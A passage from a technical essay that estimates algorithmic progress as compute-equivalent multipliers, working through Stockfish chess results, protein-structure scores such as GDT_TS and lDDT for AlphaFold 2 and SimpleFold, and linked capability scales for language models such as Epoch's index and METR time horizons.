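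The same pair shows how much the choice of opponents matters. Stockfish's developers test new versions against older ones, and in those tests version 13 is ahead by 631 points. On a public list that includes many different engines, the gap is 379. With the slope of 242, the first gap converts to a multiplier of about 400 and the second to 37. The second is close to the measured 32, but one accurate estimate doesn't validate the slope, especially since Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

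Affordable processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish over the same eight years. Giving Stockfish 3 that much extra compute closed 189 points of the gap. Hippke divided 189 by each of the two rating gaps and concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of progress and algorithms the rest. But those gaps measure differences in software, so the gain from hardware should be added to them before calculating compute's share. The formula for the algorithmic share avoids this problem and gives 62.5% for a multiplier of 32 and 8-fold growth in compute.

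An earlier experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), ran a newer chess engine at the speed of old computers. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of itself and older engines used to calibrate the ratings. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. The newer methods were equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude more compute. In 2021, Hippke measured Stockfish's speed on old chips more directly and moved the date to 1997, still about nine years before desktop computers reached that rating with the engines of their time.

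The 2020 experiment holds the old score fixed, as Hernandez and Brown did for ImageNet, while the Stockfish 3 match holds the new one fixed. The results can differ because some new software is better on any computer, while some is better only on a fast one. Christiano (2021) set out to investigate this distinction in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Hippke found that the newer engine's advantage shrank on very slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware.

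Adamczewski (2022) also studied old and new chess engines, keeping the processor's clock speed fixed. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in the history of computer chess. This needn't contradict the result for Stockfish, which covers eight years of one exceptionally successful engine.

### Search compute and training compute

Most of the compute in these chess comparisons is inference compute, which the engines use to search for moves during a game. The ImageNet multiplier of 44 is for training compute, which developers use once per model, while Stockfish's multiplier of 32 applies to the search for every move it plays. The lower number for Stockfish therefore doesn't mean that chess methods improved less than image classifiers did.

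Search multipliers can also leave out training compute. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network that its developers trained in advance. The figure of 32 includes only thinking time, so gains that partly came from training compute are counted as software improvements. Stockfish 8 had no such network, so its results are easier to interpret.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* measured how training compute trades off against search compute in Hex. It tested programs trained with different amounts of compute on a 9 × 9 board and varied the size of their search from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search compute at the same rating, until the search was reduced to a single position. At that rate, a training multiplier of 1,000 is equivalent to a search multiplier of about 3,400. The rate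 comes from one game and one family of programs, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in chess.

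## GDT and lDDT scores for protein structures

GDT_TS and lDDT, the two most common scores for predicted protein structures, measure how well a prediction matches the structure found by experiment. Both have a maximum of 100. Game-playing programs don't have a fixed target like this, and can gain rating points for a long time by beating stronger and stronger opponents.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Amino acids in the chain are called residues. Each residue has a central carbon atom, the Cα atom, and together these atoms trace the protein's backbone. Neighbouring Cα atoms are about 3.8 ångströms (Å) apart, where 1 Å is one ten-billionth of a metre.

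### How the two scores work

Zemla (2003), in *LGA*, described the method behind GDT_TS, which stands for global distance test, total score. Software lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one and counts the Cα atoms within a set distance of their correct positions. It does this for four distances, and for each it looks for the superposition that brings the most atoms within range. If *P*(*d*) is the percentage of Cα atoms within *d* Å, then

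GDT_TS = (*P*(1) + *P*(2) + *P*(4) + *P*(8)) / 4

Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, introduced the local distance difference test, which needs no superposition. It takes every pair of atoms in different residues that are less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure and compares that distance with the distance between the same two atoms in the prediction. If *Q*(*d*) is the percentage of these distances that the prediction gets right to within *d* Å, then

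lDDT = (*Q*(0.5) + *Q*(1) + *Q*(2) + *Q*(4)) / 4

Suppose two atoms are 10 Å apart in the experiment and 11.3 Å apart in the prediction. The difference of 1.3 Å is within the 2 Å and 4 Å limits but not the other two, so the pair earns half credit.

GDT_TS and lDDT can differ sharply for the same prediction. Suppose a protein has two equal rigid parts joined by a hinge, and a prediction gets both parts right but bends the hinge wrongly. GDT_TS may be close to 50, because a superposition can match only one part at a time. lDDT stays near 100, because most short distances lie within a single part.

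*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. The paper describes networks of several sizes trained to predict protein structures, with a training objective that includes a term modeled on lDDT. Leaving this term out of the last stage of training for a network with about 700 million parameters lowered its lDDT on 183 test proteins from 76.7 to 71.1, but its GDT_TS was 78.5 either way. A network about a seventh of the size, trained with the term throughout, scored 72.1 on lDDT. Measured by lDDT, the term was therefore equivalent to more than a sevenfold increase in size, even though it made no difference to GDT_TS.

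### Why the top of GDT_TS is flat

Ignoring small differences between the four superpositions, each atom earns credit in steps.

| Distance from the correct position | Share of full credit |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 Å | 100% |
| 1 to 2 Å | 75% |
| 2 to 4 Å | 50% |
| 4 to 8 Å | 25% |
| More than 8 Å | 0% |

Moving an atom from 9 Å away to 7 Å adds a quarter of its credit, but moving it from 0.9 Å to 0.1 Å adds nothing, so a prediction can score 100 with every atom almost 1 Å out of place.

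A prediction can score a GDT_TS of 92 with 100% of its atoms within 8 Å, 100% within 4 Å, 95% within 2 Å and 73% within 1 Å. Of the eight missing points, 6.75 come from the 1 Å limit and 1.25 from the 2 Å limit. The overall fold is already right, so a better method can gain points only through small corrections.

GDT_HA, the high-accuracy version, uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. It drops the easiest test and adds a harder one, so scores are lower and have more room to improve. Here are two hypothetical predictions of the same protein.

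| Percentage of atoms within | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Å | 30 | 50 |
| 1 Å | 73 | 76 |
| 2 Å | 95 | 92 |
| 4 Å | 100 | 96 |
| 8 Å | 100 | 100 |
| **GDT_TS** | 92 | 91 |
| **GDT_HA** | 74.5 | 78.5 |

A scores higher than B on GDT_TS but lower on GDT_HA. A strictly increasing transform, such as the logit, preserves order, so GDT_HA can't be GDT_TS on another scale. A multiplier measured with GDT_HA can therefore differ from one measured with GDT_TS, and both can be right. GDT_TS suits a biologist who wants to know a protein's general shape, and GDT_HA suits a chemist who needs to know where the atoms are.

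Strict limits also make scores sensitive to errors that have little to do with folding. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared number formats for the part of its network that outputs atomic coordinates. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers lowered lDDT significantly but hardly changed a score for how well two molecules fit together.

### When experiments disagree

Two experiments on the same protein rarely give identical coordinates. Proteins flex, some have ends with no settled position, and packing them into a crystal can push parts out of their usual place. Some proteins also change shape when they bind another molecule, and a few can switch between two folds. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks include only one correct structure per protein, so a prediction of another real shape loses points.

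Suppose 10% of a protein's residues form a loose tail. If a second experiment finds the tail more than 8 Å from its position in the first and the rest matches, the second structure scores 90 against the first. If the tail is only 3 Å away, the score is 95, or 92.5 on GDT_HA. A prediction might match the tail in the first experiment by luck, but no method could do so reliably from the amino acid sequence alone. The highest score a method can reliably reach therefore varies from protein to protein.

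CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest held every two years in which research groups predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. John Moult, a co-founder, has said that a GDT_TS of about 90 is informally considered competitive with experimental results. This is a rule of thumb for a typical protein, and predictions of rigid proteins can score well above it.

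Multipliers for scores in the low 90s are very uncertain without a better estimate of the ceiling. For a new method that raises GDT_TS from 92 to 93, with *b* at 0.25 as in the earlier examples, the multiplier is 1.7 if the ceiling is 100, 5.1 if it is 95 and 16 if it is 94.

### AlphaFold 2 and a slope from five systems

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, won CASP14 in 2020 with a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Its median was 87.0 on the hardest targets, which had no similar known structure to serve as a template.

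These numbers depend on how the evaluators score the predictions. Wang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on 70 proteins from the same contest and got a median of 85.5 and a mean of 78.3. CASP normally divides large proteins into parts and scores each part, while Wang and colleagues scored whole chains, which probably explains much of the difference. They also ran the system without templates.

In the study that gave the chess slope of 242, Thompson and colleagues also estimated how GDT_TS rises with compute. They read about 200 papers from CASP7 to CASP13 but could extract compute figures for only five systems, including AlphaFold 2 and its predecessor, AlphaFold 1. For AlphaFold 1, they assumed four times the compute of a similar network, and they warn that this may be too low. Their fitted line is

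GDT_TS = 1.11 + 6.69 log₁₀(compute)

with compute in billions of operations. The slope's standard error is 1.47.

The two highest scores they quote are 69 and 92. At 6.69 points per tenfold increase, that 23-point rise corresponds to a multiplier of about 2,700. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives a range from about 660 to 25,000. A 95% confidence interval is much wider, because a line through five points leaves only three degrees of freedom. The slope could be anywhere from about 2 to 11, which gives multipliers from about 270 billion down to about 100.

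The multiplier also depends on which score is used. Thompson and colleagues describe their data as scores on the hardest targets, for which AlphaFold 2's published median was 87. Using 87 instead of 92 lowers the multiplier from 2,700 to about 490. AlphaFold 2's official median of 92.4 and the mean of 78.3 describe the same system, yet the gap between them would convert to a multiplier of about 130.

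The line also can't continue far past AlphaFold 2. It predicts a score of about 89 at AlphaFold 2's compute, 100 at about 50 times as much, and 107 at 500 times. Any real curve must flatten before then, so the last few points take more compute than the line implies.

As in chess, the slope includes gains from better methods, which tends to make the multiplier too small. The calculation is also partly circular, because AlphaFold 2's high score helps determine the slope used to convert its lead into compute. These objections suggest that 2,700 is too low, but five data points are too few to estimate by how much.

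### More compute for an older method

A more direct test gives an older method extra compute and changes nothing else. Thompson and colleagues report such a test for Rosetta, a program that builds many candidate structures for a protein and looks for the most plausible. Its developers run it on volunteers' home computers through the Rosetta@home project, and they increased the compute by generating more candidates for each protein.

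| Difficulty of target | Fitted GDT_TS at one unit of compute | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 32.1 | 0.3 points |
| Medium | 65.6 | 0.8 points |
| Easy | 77.0 | 0.6 points |

These gains come from the study's regression table. The study's text gives 3%, 8% and 6%, ten times as large. The table's standard errors and other statistics match the smaller figures, so the text probably has a misplaced decimal point.

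On hard targets, at 0.3 points per tenfold increase, a rise from 32 to AlphaFold 2's median of 87 would take about 180 tenfold increases. At 3 points, it would take 18, more than twice the number of tenfold increases in training compute from AlexNet to the largest recent runs. A linear extrapolation over that distance is unreliable, but both rates are low enough that generating more candidates was not a practical way to reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

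Rosetta might not get there even with unlimited compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. A program with exact physics and unlimited time could examine them all and find the right one, so its multiplier would be finite but meaningless. But Rosetta judges candidates with an approximate formula. For any protein where that formula rates a wrong shape above the right one, more candidates won't help, and the multiplier is undefined.

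None of this applies to AlphaFold 1, which was also a neural network. Finding its reference curve would require retraining it with several amounts of compute.

### One architecture at six sizes

Wang and colleagues built SimpleFold and trained it at six sizes, which makes it useful here. It uses the same kind of transformer blocks as a language model and leaves out most of AlphaFold 2's specialised parts. To predict a structure, it starts from random atom positions and moves them into place over several hundred steps, with one pass through the network at each step.

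The table shows mean scores on the 70 proteins from CASP14 and on CAMEO22, a generally easier set of 183 proteins. Operations are for one pass on a protein of 256 residues.

| System | Operations per pass (billions) | GDT_TS, CASP14 | lDDT, CASP14 | GDT_TS, CAMEO22 | lDDT, CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 67 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 72.1 |
| 360 million | 190 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 77.3 |
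| 700 million | 310 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| 1.1 billion | 496 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 750 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 78.2 |
| 3 billion | 1,382 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 30,935 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 81.6 |

From the smallest SimpleFold model to the largest, GDT_TS rises by 9.6 points per tenfold increase in operations on CASP14, but by only 4.2 on CAMEO22, where scores start much higher. On CAMEO22, the largest model scores 0.3 points higher than the next largest in GDT_TS but 0.9 lower in lDDT. Its lDDT is the same as that of the model with 360 million parameters, so by that measure the last sevenfold increase in operations brought no improvement.

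SimpleFold would need 32 times the operations of its largest version to match AlphaFold 2's score of 78.3 on CASP14 if its score kept rising at the average slope. At the slope of the last step, it would need about 18,000 times as many.

The three-point formula for an error floor gives a third answer, that SimpleFold would never match AlphaFold 2. The versions with 100 million, 700 million and 3 billion parameters are almost evenly spaced in operations per pass, and their distances from a perfect score are 48.7, 40.9 and 36.1 points. The estimated floor is 28.4 points, so GDT_TS would level off at about 71.6, below AlphaFold 2's score. If the largest version had scored just one point higher, the floor would be about 18 and the answer would be about 3,500 times. With only 70 proteins, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

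The versions also differed in training data and batch size. The first five trained on about 2 million structures and the largest on 8.7 million. The largest also processed three times as many examples per training step as the next largest, so its compute per step was about 5.5 times as high, not the 1.8 times that the table suggests. The final gain therefore required a larger increase in training compute than in model size.

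Extra data can also raise the score without a larger network. The 700-million-parameter version scored 50.1 on CASP14 when it trained only on about 160,000 experimental structures. Adding structures predicted by other systems raised its score to 59.1. Many of those predictions came from AlphaFold 2, so SimpleFold's curve can't show what researchers could have achieved before AlphaFold 2. To test how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the other systems' predictions with SimpleFold's own. After two rounds, the score was 56.5, which recovers about 70% of the gain.

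Which system scores higher also depends on the test proteins. On 62 proteins designed from scratch, the largest SimpleFold had a mean GDT_TS of 87.7, compared with 85.0 for AlphaFold 2.

SimpleFold's inference compute can also be varied without retraining by changing the number of steps. These are the CASP14 results for the version with 700 million parameters.

| Steps | GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| 50 | 40.2 |
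| 100 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 57.2 |
| 200 | 58.8 |
| 250 | 59.3 |
| 500 | 59.1 |

The curve flattens at about 200 steps, more than 40 points below the maximum score. A new method that scored 65 would probably have no finite multiplier in steps, although the larger versions of SimpleFold come close to that score.

The number of steps also affects compute comparisons. One pass through the largest SimpleFold takes less than a twentieth as many operations as one pass through AlphaFold 2. But SimpleFold made 500 passes per structure for its main results, or about 690 trillion operations for a protein of 256 residues. AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back in three times, so it makes four passes, or about 124 trillion operations. In Wang and colleagues' timings for proteins of that length, AlphaFold 2 took 8 seconds and SimpleFold took 37.

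### From single proteins to complexes

By CASP16, in 2024, the contest's assessors considered it a nearly solved problem to predict the fold of a single protein domain (a compact part that folds on its own). Much of the competition has since moved to complexes, in which several molecules bind together. Complexes of antibodies and their targets, called antigens, are especially hard to predict and matter for drug development.

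Zhou and colleagues' results on FoldBench, a benchmark that covers both kinds of problem, show the difference. A prediction of an antibody–antigen complex counts as a success if it scores at least 0.23 on DockQ, which measures how accurately the prediction places the two molecules relative to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | lDDT, single proteins | Success rate, antibody–antigen |
|---|---|---|
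| Chai-1 | 87 | 23.6% |
| Boltz-1 | 87 | 33.5% |
| Protenix-0.5 | 87.7 | 41.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 88 | 47.9% |
| SeedFold | 88.9 | 53.2% |

The systems score within about two points of each other on single proteins, but the best success rate on antibodies is more than twice the worst. A multiplier based on the single-protein scores would be nearly useless. AlphaFold 3's published lDDT is a whole number, so the unrounded score could be anywhere from 87.5 to 88.5. With *b* at 0.25 and a ceiling of 100, SeedFold's multiplier over AlphaFold 3 is therefore between 1.1 and 1.6. With a ceiling of 90, the same rounding gives a range of 3 to 26.

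Zhou and colleagues also tested different ways of enlarging an AlphaFold 3-style network with 432 million parameters. Doubling the width of its main module, which represents relationships between pairs of residues, gave the largest gains in lDDT. Doubling the width again, to 923 million parameters in total, gave smaller gains. Doubling the number of layers instead helped less than the first doubling of width, although both changes slowed training from 0.15 to 0.10 steps per second. To an analyst who had only tried adding layers, the gain from a wider network would look like an algorithmic advance.

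*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduces OpenDDE, a 655-million-parameter system that reached a 70.0% success rate on FoldBench's antibody–antigen complexes. The paper also plots the performance of six systems against their training scale and describes the trend as a scaling law. Because the six systems differ in architecture and data, this curve has the same weakness as the line through Thompson and colleagues' five systems.

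The plot's measure of training compute is also a problem, because it multiplies the amount of training data by the number of parameters, which gives 1.33 × 10¹⁹ for OpenDDE. OpenDDE's main module is three times as wide as AlphaFold 3's, so it has about three times the parameters but uses about nine times the compute. A multiplier based on parameters would capture only a third of that increase.

OpenDDE's inference tests do keep the method fixed. The system generated more and more candidate structures for each complex and used its own confidence score to choose one. On FoldBench, the share of chosen structures with a DockQ above 0.8 rose from about 28% to 34%. When the researchers used the experimental structure to pick the best candidate, the success rate rose much more, from about 66% to over 90%. The extra compute produced good structures that the confidence score failed to select. Only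 the results chosen by confidence score can give a meaningful multiplier for someone who doesn't already know the experimental structure, and a better way of choosing could improve those results without improving the candidates.

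## Scales that extend past a single test's maximum

When systems bunch near the top of one test, as they have for single proteins, researchers move to a harder one, and scores on the two tests can't be compared directly. One remedy is to link the tests. Researchers can use the results of systems that took both to work out how much harder the new test is, then put every system and every test on one scale with no fixed maximum. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from published language-model results and used it to estimate compute-equivalent multipliers.

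### How linking works

Ho and colleagues give each model *m* a capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, so the logit of the score is *α*(*C* − *D*). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is high when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

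In this example, both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

C and D score almost the same on the easy test, and A scores about the same as a much worse model on the hard test. But B's scores on both tests are informative. B is 2 units above the easy test and 2 below the hard one, so the tests are 4 units apart. B plays the same role as an intermediate opponent in a chain of chess engines.

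The real data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. The data determine only relative positions, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

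Scores near a maximum have little influence on these capability estimates. With a slope of 1, an extra 0.1 units of capability raises the predicted score by 2.5 points at 50% but by 0.1 points at 99%. The fit minimises errors in raw scores, so a model's estimated capability depends mostly on the tests where it scores in the middle of the range. The fit is weakest for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, most of their scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

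### From capability to a multiplier

The next step relates capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from each unit of log compute, and *b* represents the quality of the methods. If better methods raise *b* by Δ*b*, an old and a new model with the same capability satisfy

*k* ln *F*(old) = *k* ln *F*(new) + Δ*b*

and the multiplier is

*m* = *F*(old) / *F*(new) = exp(Δ*b* / *k*)

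Ho and colleagues estimated *k* within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in compute, so that better methods would not affect the estimate. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly multiplier of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Across the three families, estimates of this multiplier range from 1 to 50, including their confidence intervals.

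| Family | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A small *k* raises the multiplier twice over. It is the denominator of Δ*b*/*k*, and it also enlarges Δ*b*, because the less compute explains, the more of the progress is left for methods to explain. Suppose capability rises by *G* a year while compute grows by a factor *g*. Then Δ*b* = *G* − *k* ln *g*, and

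*m* = exp(*G* / *k*) / *g*

This formula closely reproduces the published estimates when *G* is 0.55 and compute grows 4.5-fold a year. It also gives the effect of smaller slopes.

| *k* | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 0.168 | 5.9 |
| 0.12 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 54 |
| 0.05 | about 13,000 |

A small *k* therefore affects the multiplier in the same way as a nearby ceiling, because the reference curve is almost flat in both cases. Linking tests removes the flattening that a test's maximum causes, but the old method's curve may still flatten for other reasons, and a slope estimated from four models may be too low. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 and were more suspicious of the estimate based on it, but they had no strong reason to exclude that estimate.

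They also estimated *k* from every model with a known training budget, which gave a *k* of 0.22 and a yearly multiplier of 2.7 (interval 1.1 to 6.5). Like the slope fitted across different chess programs, this *k* includes some of the gain from better methods, so the multiplier is probably too low. A regression on compute and release date together gave a yearly multiplier of 20 (interval 7 to 40). Compute and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate with any regression.

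### Comparing models at the same level

Ho and colleagues also looked for models that reached a given capability with less compute than earlier ones. This method doesn't require an estimate of *k*. They divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started from the first model to reach it and fitted a trend line through the later models that set new records for low compute.

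| Capability band | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 400 |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 300 |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 10 |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 40 |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 20 |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 10 |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 2 |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 2 |

The median multiplier is about 10, but the multipliers range from 2 to 400. The largest are in the middle of the scale and the smallest are at the top, so a ceiling can't be the cause.

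The width of the bands may partly explain this. With *k* at 0.168, the top of a band takes six times as much compute as the bottom, so two models in the same band can differ sixfold in compute while using the same methods. Short intervals between releases are another problem. Ho and colleagues warn that carelessly annualizing GPT-5's fivefold saving over Grok 4, released about a month earlier, would give a yearly improvement factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. They consider the band method less reliable than their main one.

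With compute held fixed instead, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, a 16-fold range, with a median of about 0.4. These gains convert to multipliers of 1.8 to about 14,000 when *k* is 0.168.

A separate analysis from December 2025 applied the same approach to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages scores on ten benchmarks, using models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of 12 index levels, the author fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The yearly multiplier was about 9 at level 20, 210 at level 25, 17 at level 40, 30,000 at level 45 and 2 at level 50. The median across all 12 levels was 16. The geometric mean, weighted by the author's judgement of each level's reliability, was 57.

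This index has a maximum of 100, but the best model in the data scored only about 66, and the multipliers don't rise steadily with the level. The figure of 30,000 comes from less than seven months of releases. Grok 3 was the first model to reach level 45, with a very large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Without Grok 3, the multiplier at that level is still about 3,300. Including models with less certain compute estimates produced multipliers from about 145 million to 2.65 × 10¹⁶ at levels 50 and above.

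Even a reliable figure of this kind would measure how quickly others catch up with a new capability, which can be faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers can train on the output of earlier models. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. The author's overall estimate for catching up was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

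### An S-curve or a straight line

The scale has no maximum because the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the curve with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation, where they predicted scores left out of the fit, the clipped line had an *R*² of 0.868 and the logistic curve had 0.864. Two other measures of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve, so the data don't show which shape is right.

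The choice between the clipped line and the S-curve hardly matters in the middle of the scale, but it matters a great deal near the top. If a test has a slope of 1 and the line is as steep as the S-curve is at 50%, going from 90% to 99% takes 0.36 units of capability on the line and 2.4 on the S-curve. With *k* at 0.168 in both cases, the multiplier is 8.5 for the line and 1.6 million for the S-curve.

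A multiplier calculated from the logit of a single 99% score therefore depends on a part of the curve that 1,324 scores weren't enough to determine. A capability estimate based on several tests is much more reliable, as long as some of the scores are near the middle of the scale.

Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as "saturation-proof", which is true only as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests. A model that got full marks on every test would have no finite capability under the formula.

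The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its units differ from the original ones and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The fit also uses the model's scores outside that range, but moves any below 0.1% or above 99.9% to those limits. It assumes less noise near 0% and 100% than in the middle. This assumption is realistic, but it gives near-perfect scores more influence than they had in the original fit, so the shape of the curve near the top matters more.

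The methodology page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, going from 90% to 99% takes about 30 points on WeirdML and 11 on ARC-AGI. The same nine-percentage-point gain can represent very different amounts of progress on tests of equal difficulty.

### Task length as a scale

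Another way to extend a scale past a single test's maximum is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

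Time horizons rise roughly exponentially as capability rises in a straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

in minutes, with an *R*² of 0.85. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a multiplier from the same measure. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *F* training compute and *A* the amount by which better methods multiply that compute. If the horizon is a power of effective compute, then

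ln *Y* = constant + *γ*(ln *A* + ln *F*)

Rearranging gives the yearly growth of *A*:

growth of ln *A* = (growth of ln *Y*) / *γ* − growth of ln *F*

As with *k*, Whitfill and colleagues estimated *γ* within two model families that each share a training recipe, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They got 0.454, which means ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The resulting yearly multiplier is about 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37.

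This is much lower than the 20 that Ho and colleagues got from LLaMA 3.1, mainly because the speed of progress differs. The slopes are almost the same, since converting a *k* of 0.12 with the time-horizon formula gives a *γ* of 0.44. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 is a doubling every 7 months, whereas a capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling about every 4 months. At the faster rate, with *γ* and compute growth unchanged, Whitfill and colleagues' formula would give about 25.

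Their reference curve also levels off at the top, even though time has no maximum. They suggest this may be because Llama 3's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, so the larger models used their compute either less or more efficiently than a balanced design would. Adjusting for this improved the fit but didn't entirely straighten the curve. If *γ* at the frontier were half the estimated value, the yearly multiplier would be almost 50 instead of 3.5.

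The measurement also has a limit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, points out that a model's horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks. As a model approaches the maximum score, a few more successes can lengthen its estimated horizon enormously, and a model that completed every task would have no finite horizon. METR said in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

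### What one unit of capability means

The essay's main objection is that capability has no natural unit. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. If time horizon were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it, whereas on Epoch's index it is part of a fairly steady rise.

The intervals on Epoch's index depend on the curve Epoch assumes. Its formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, but another curve that fits the data equally well could make them unequal. According to the essay, this is a fairly minor problem for the broad trend, because index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

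More seriously, people design benchmarks to separate the models of their time. If new tests covered ever narrower ranges of difficulty, slow progress could look steady. The fit can distinguish such a change in the tests from a change in the models only under the assumption that benchmark curves differ just in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

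The multiplier depends heavily on the speed of the trend. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in 2024. With *k* at 0.168 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, those speeds give multipliers of 1.8 and 13. METR's horizons show a similar acceleration, but according to the essay, the two measures may share an artefact and so may not confirm each other.

Epoch AI accepts that a single index value means nothing alone, but defends using the index to compare models. It says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion to the index. Ho and colleagues say that estimating algorithmic progress doesn't require each unit to have an intuitive meaning.

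The choice of tests also affects the scale. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks that major developers report with ones that they don't, in case developers had tuned their models to the former. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which wasn't a statistically significant difference but is equivalent to a factor of 2 in compute when *k* is 0.168.

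Random subsets can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as an emphasis on mathematics and reasoning. A single number also can't show where a model specialises. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on software problems and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, and a model can score several points higher on one of these than on the general index.

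A multiplier can be valid even if the scale has no natural unit. Multiplying all capabilities by ten also multiplies Δ*b* and *k* by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Even if the scale were stretched unevenly, the distortion would largely cancel out if Δ*b* and *k* came from the same part of it. But Ho and colleagues took *k* from LLaMA models and applied it to gains among the most capable systems, many of which are further up the scale. If one unit at the frontier equalled 1.5 units lower down, their estimate of 6 would become about 30.

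## Whether the choice of scale changes the algorithmic share across domains

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, increasing the yearly multiplier for language models from 6 to 30 raises the algorithmic share only from 54% to 69%. That 15-point difference can still change whether algorithms appear to have done more for language models than for chess or protein folding.
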